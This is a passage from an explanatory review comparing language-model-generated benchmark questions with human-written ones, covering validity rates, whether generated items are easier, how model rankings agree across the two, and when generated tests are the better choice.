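A language model can also write whole questions instead of supplying or joining pieces. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) compared such questions with human-written ones from two reading tests. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP's require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Both tests also include edited versions of their items. CondaQA's scope edits change which part of a sentence the negation covers, and DROP's compositional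 edits add a reasoning step to a question, much as appending does.

The generator was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024. It did badly with instructions based on those for human annotators, so the researchers broke the task into steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first one to pass a series of filters, each another call to a language model. One of the researchers then checked larger samples of about 100 items and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, meaning that they followed the original guidelines.

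Gill and colleagues also asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated and human-written items without telling them which was which. The table shows the share of each kind that they considered valid.

| Item | Generated, according to the author | Generated, according to the annotators | Human-written, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 77.4% | 64.5% | 58.1% |
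| CondaQA scope edits | 87.1% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| DROP questions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP compositional edits | 53.1% | 78.1% | 84.4% |

The author was more lenient than the annotators on everything except compositional edits, the items most like appended questions. Of the 32 compositional edits, the author accepted 17 (53%) and the annotators accepted 25 (78%), so the validity rate depends on who judges. The annotators also rejected more than 40% of the published CondaQA questions, so their standard differed from that of CondaQA's makers in more than strictness.

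### Were the generated questions easier?

Valid questions can still be too easy. Gill and colleagues had three people answer each valid generated question, kept the questions on which at least two agreed, and tested five models. CondaQA scores are accuracy. DROP scores measure word overlap between an answer and the gold answer, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
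|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions. On DROP the order of the models did not change, so τ is 1. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and τ is −0.2. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

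There were only 59 generated CondaQA questions, and the best and worst models on them differed by about five correct answers, so a few lucky answers could reorder the whole ranking.

Most of the 23-point gap on DROP seems to come from the choice of human-written questions. These were questions for which earlier researchers had written compositional edits, and they were unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from DROP's ordinary test set, it scored 83.1, almost the same as on the generated questions. They could not find out what made the earlier selection so hard. Numerical answers were more common in it than in DROP as a whole, but they were even more common among the generated questions.

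CondaQA has no such discrepancy, so its gap, though smaller at 6.8 points on average, is better evidence that the generated questions were easier. They were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

Filtering may also have contributed. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied tests of whether a model prefers the acceptable sentence in a nearly identical pair. They had three recent language models check the labels on English and Quebec French pairs, and compared the results with human judgements. The language models rejected some pairs whose labels most people supported. Ten smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that the main checker wrongly rejected than on those it accepted. Removing everything the checker rejected raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than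 removing the same number of pairs at random.

A language model that checks a test thus tends to discard examples that other language models find hard, even when people have no trouble with them. This mainly distorted the scores, as the ranking of the ten models barely changed (τ at least 0.87). The checkers also missed many bad labels. On the English data, they caught at most a fifth of them when asked to choose between the sentences, while a single human judge caught nearly half.

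### Stronger generators

Newer models write fewer invalid questions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), models wrote questions and other models tried to find fault with them. GPT-4o's questions survived this check in 37 of 44 cases, and GPT-5.2's in all 44. Because the critics were also models, some questions may have flaws that none of them noticed.

In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe BenchHarness, a system that runs on GPT-6.1 Sol and turns existing annotated data into new tests of text, images and audio. Human reviewers passed 98–99% of the items on each of three criteria. Models scored lower on the new tests than on the benchmarks that supplied the data, and the gaps between models were wider. Generated questions therefore need not be easier, but a harder test may measure something different from its source, so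 higher difficulty alone doesn't show that the two agree.

Asking a model for hard questions may not produce them. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate the difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All of the models struggled to recognise hard items, and GPT 5.4 in particular tended to underestimate difficulty. BenchHarness can avoid relying on such estimates by analysing a model's errors on a first version of the test and using them to design new items. The resulting test may be unfairly hard for the model whose errors were used.

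Some of the evidence for better generators comes from ratings by the generators themselves. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol built science benchmarks and then rated them above human-curated ones. The two models agreed, but both were rating tests that one of them had written. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also uses model judges, and concludes that more capable models tend to produce better and more complex tests. The judges' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with those of one person on 50 tasks.

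Generated and human-written tests now rank models more similarly than they did in the compositional tests of 2023, although the tasks are different. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write questions from the documents behind 12 existing datasets. Model rankings on the generated and human-written questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (another measure of how well rankings agree, where 1 means the same order). Accuracies on the two sets correlated at 0.74, and models scored slightly higher on the generated questions. But a language model had reworded most of the human-written questions so that they made sense without the document, which may have made the two sets more alike.

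*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) compared generated text with two human-written collections. Twenty-five language models wrote 62,899 documents, each with a set subject, genre and audience, and the task was to identify the subject. The rankings of 24 models that turn text into numbers for classification agreed fairly well between the generated and human-written text.

| Collections compared | Spearman correlation | Kendall's τ |
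|---|---|---|
| Generated documents and book passages | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Generated documents and library records | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Book passages and library records | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The two human-written collections agreed most closely with each other, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Scores differed between collections. A simple word-count classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the book passages and 0.56 on the library records, each time after training on the same collection.

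Part of the reason is that generated documents contain their own subject label more often. The label appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of them, compared with 6.1% of the book passages. Deleting label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on the passages, far too little to explain the gap. When Bommarito told the writing models to avoid the topic words, the share of one model's documents containing them fell from 82.2% to 4.4%. However, a judge who did not know which instruction had produced each document found that fewer of them covered their assigned topics.

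Generated items are not always easier. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on items with conflicting information, 27 of them natural and 282 synthetic. The models recognised the conflict in 36.0% of the natural cases and 32.2% of the synthetic ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only 27 natural items, that is weak evidence that the two sets are equivalent. The models' average faithfulness score was 0.827 on the natural items and 0.684 on the synthetic ones.

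The difficulty gap that Gill and colleagues found therefore appears in some newer study designs but not in others. None of these studies repeats their comparison using a current generator, and none tests questions made by recombining clauses.

### When a generated test is the better choice

Generated examples are most valuable for testing combinations that natural data rarely contain. In library collections, subject and genre tend to occur together, so a model might identify the subject from the style. Bommarito's documents include a technical puzzle about quantum mechanics and agricultural conservation, which separates subject from genre. Spider-CG can likewise pair familiar clauses that nobody had put in the same question.

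A new test also helps when models have probably seen the old one, because researchers can generate its questions after a model's training has ended. *SPENCE* suggests that models have seen Spider. A new version of Spider-CG would need new source questions too.

Gill and colleagues recommend generated data for large numbers of simple checks, such as whether a model handles one particular construction, and human-written questions for complex cases and for predicting performance in real use. In text-to-SQL, a generated set could show whether a model that handles two conditions separately fails when a question joins them with "or", but a company should not use the model's accuracy on that set to decide whether its staff can rely on the system.

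A generated test will usually identify the better of two models when the gap between them is large, but small differences can reverse on human-written questions. Running both models on a few hundred human-written questions would show whether the two tests agree closely enough for the decision at hand.
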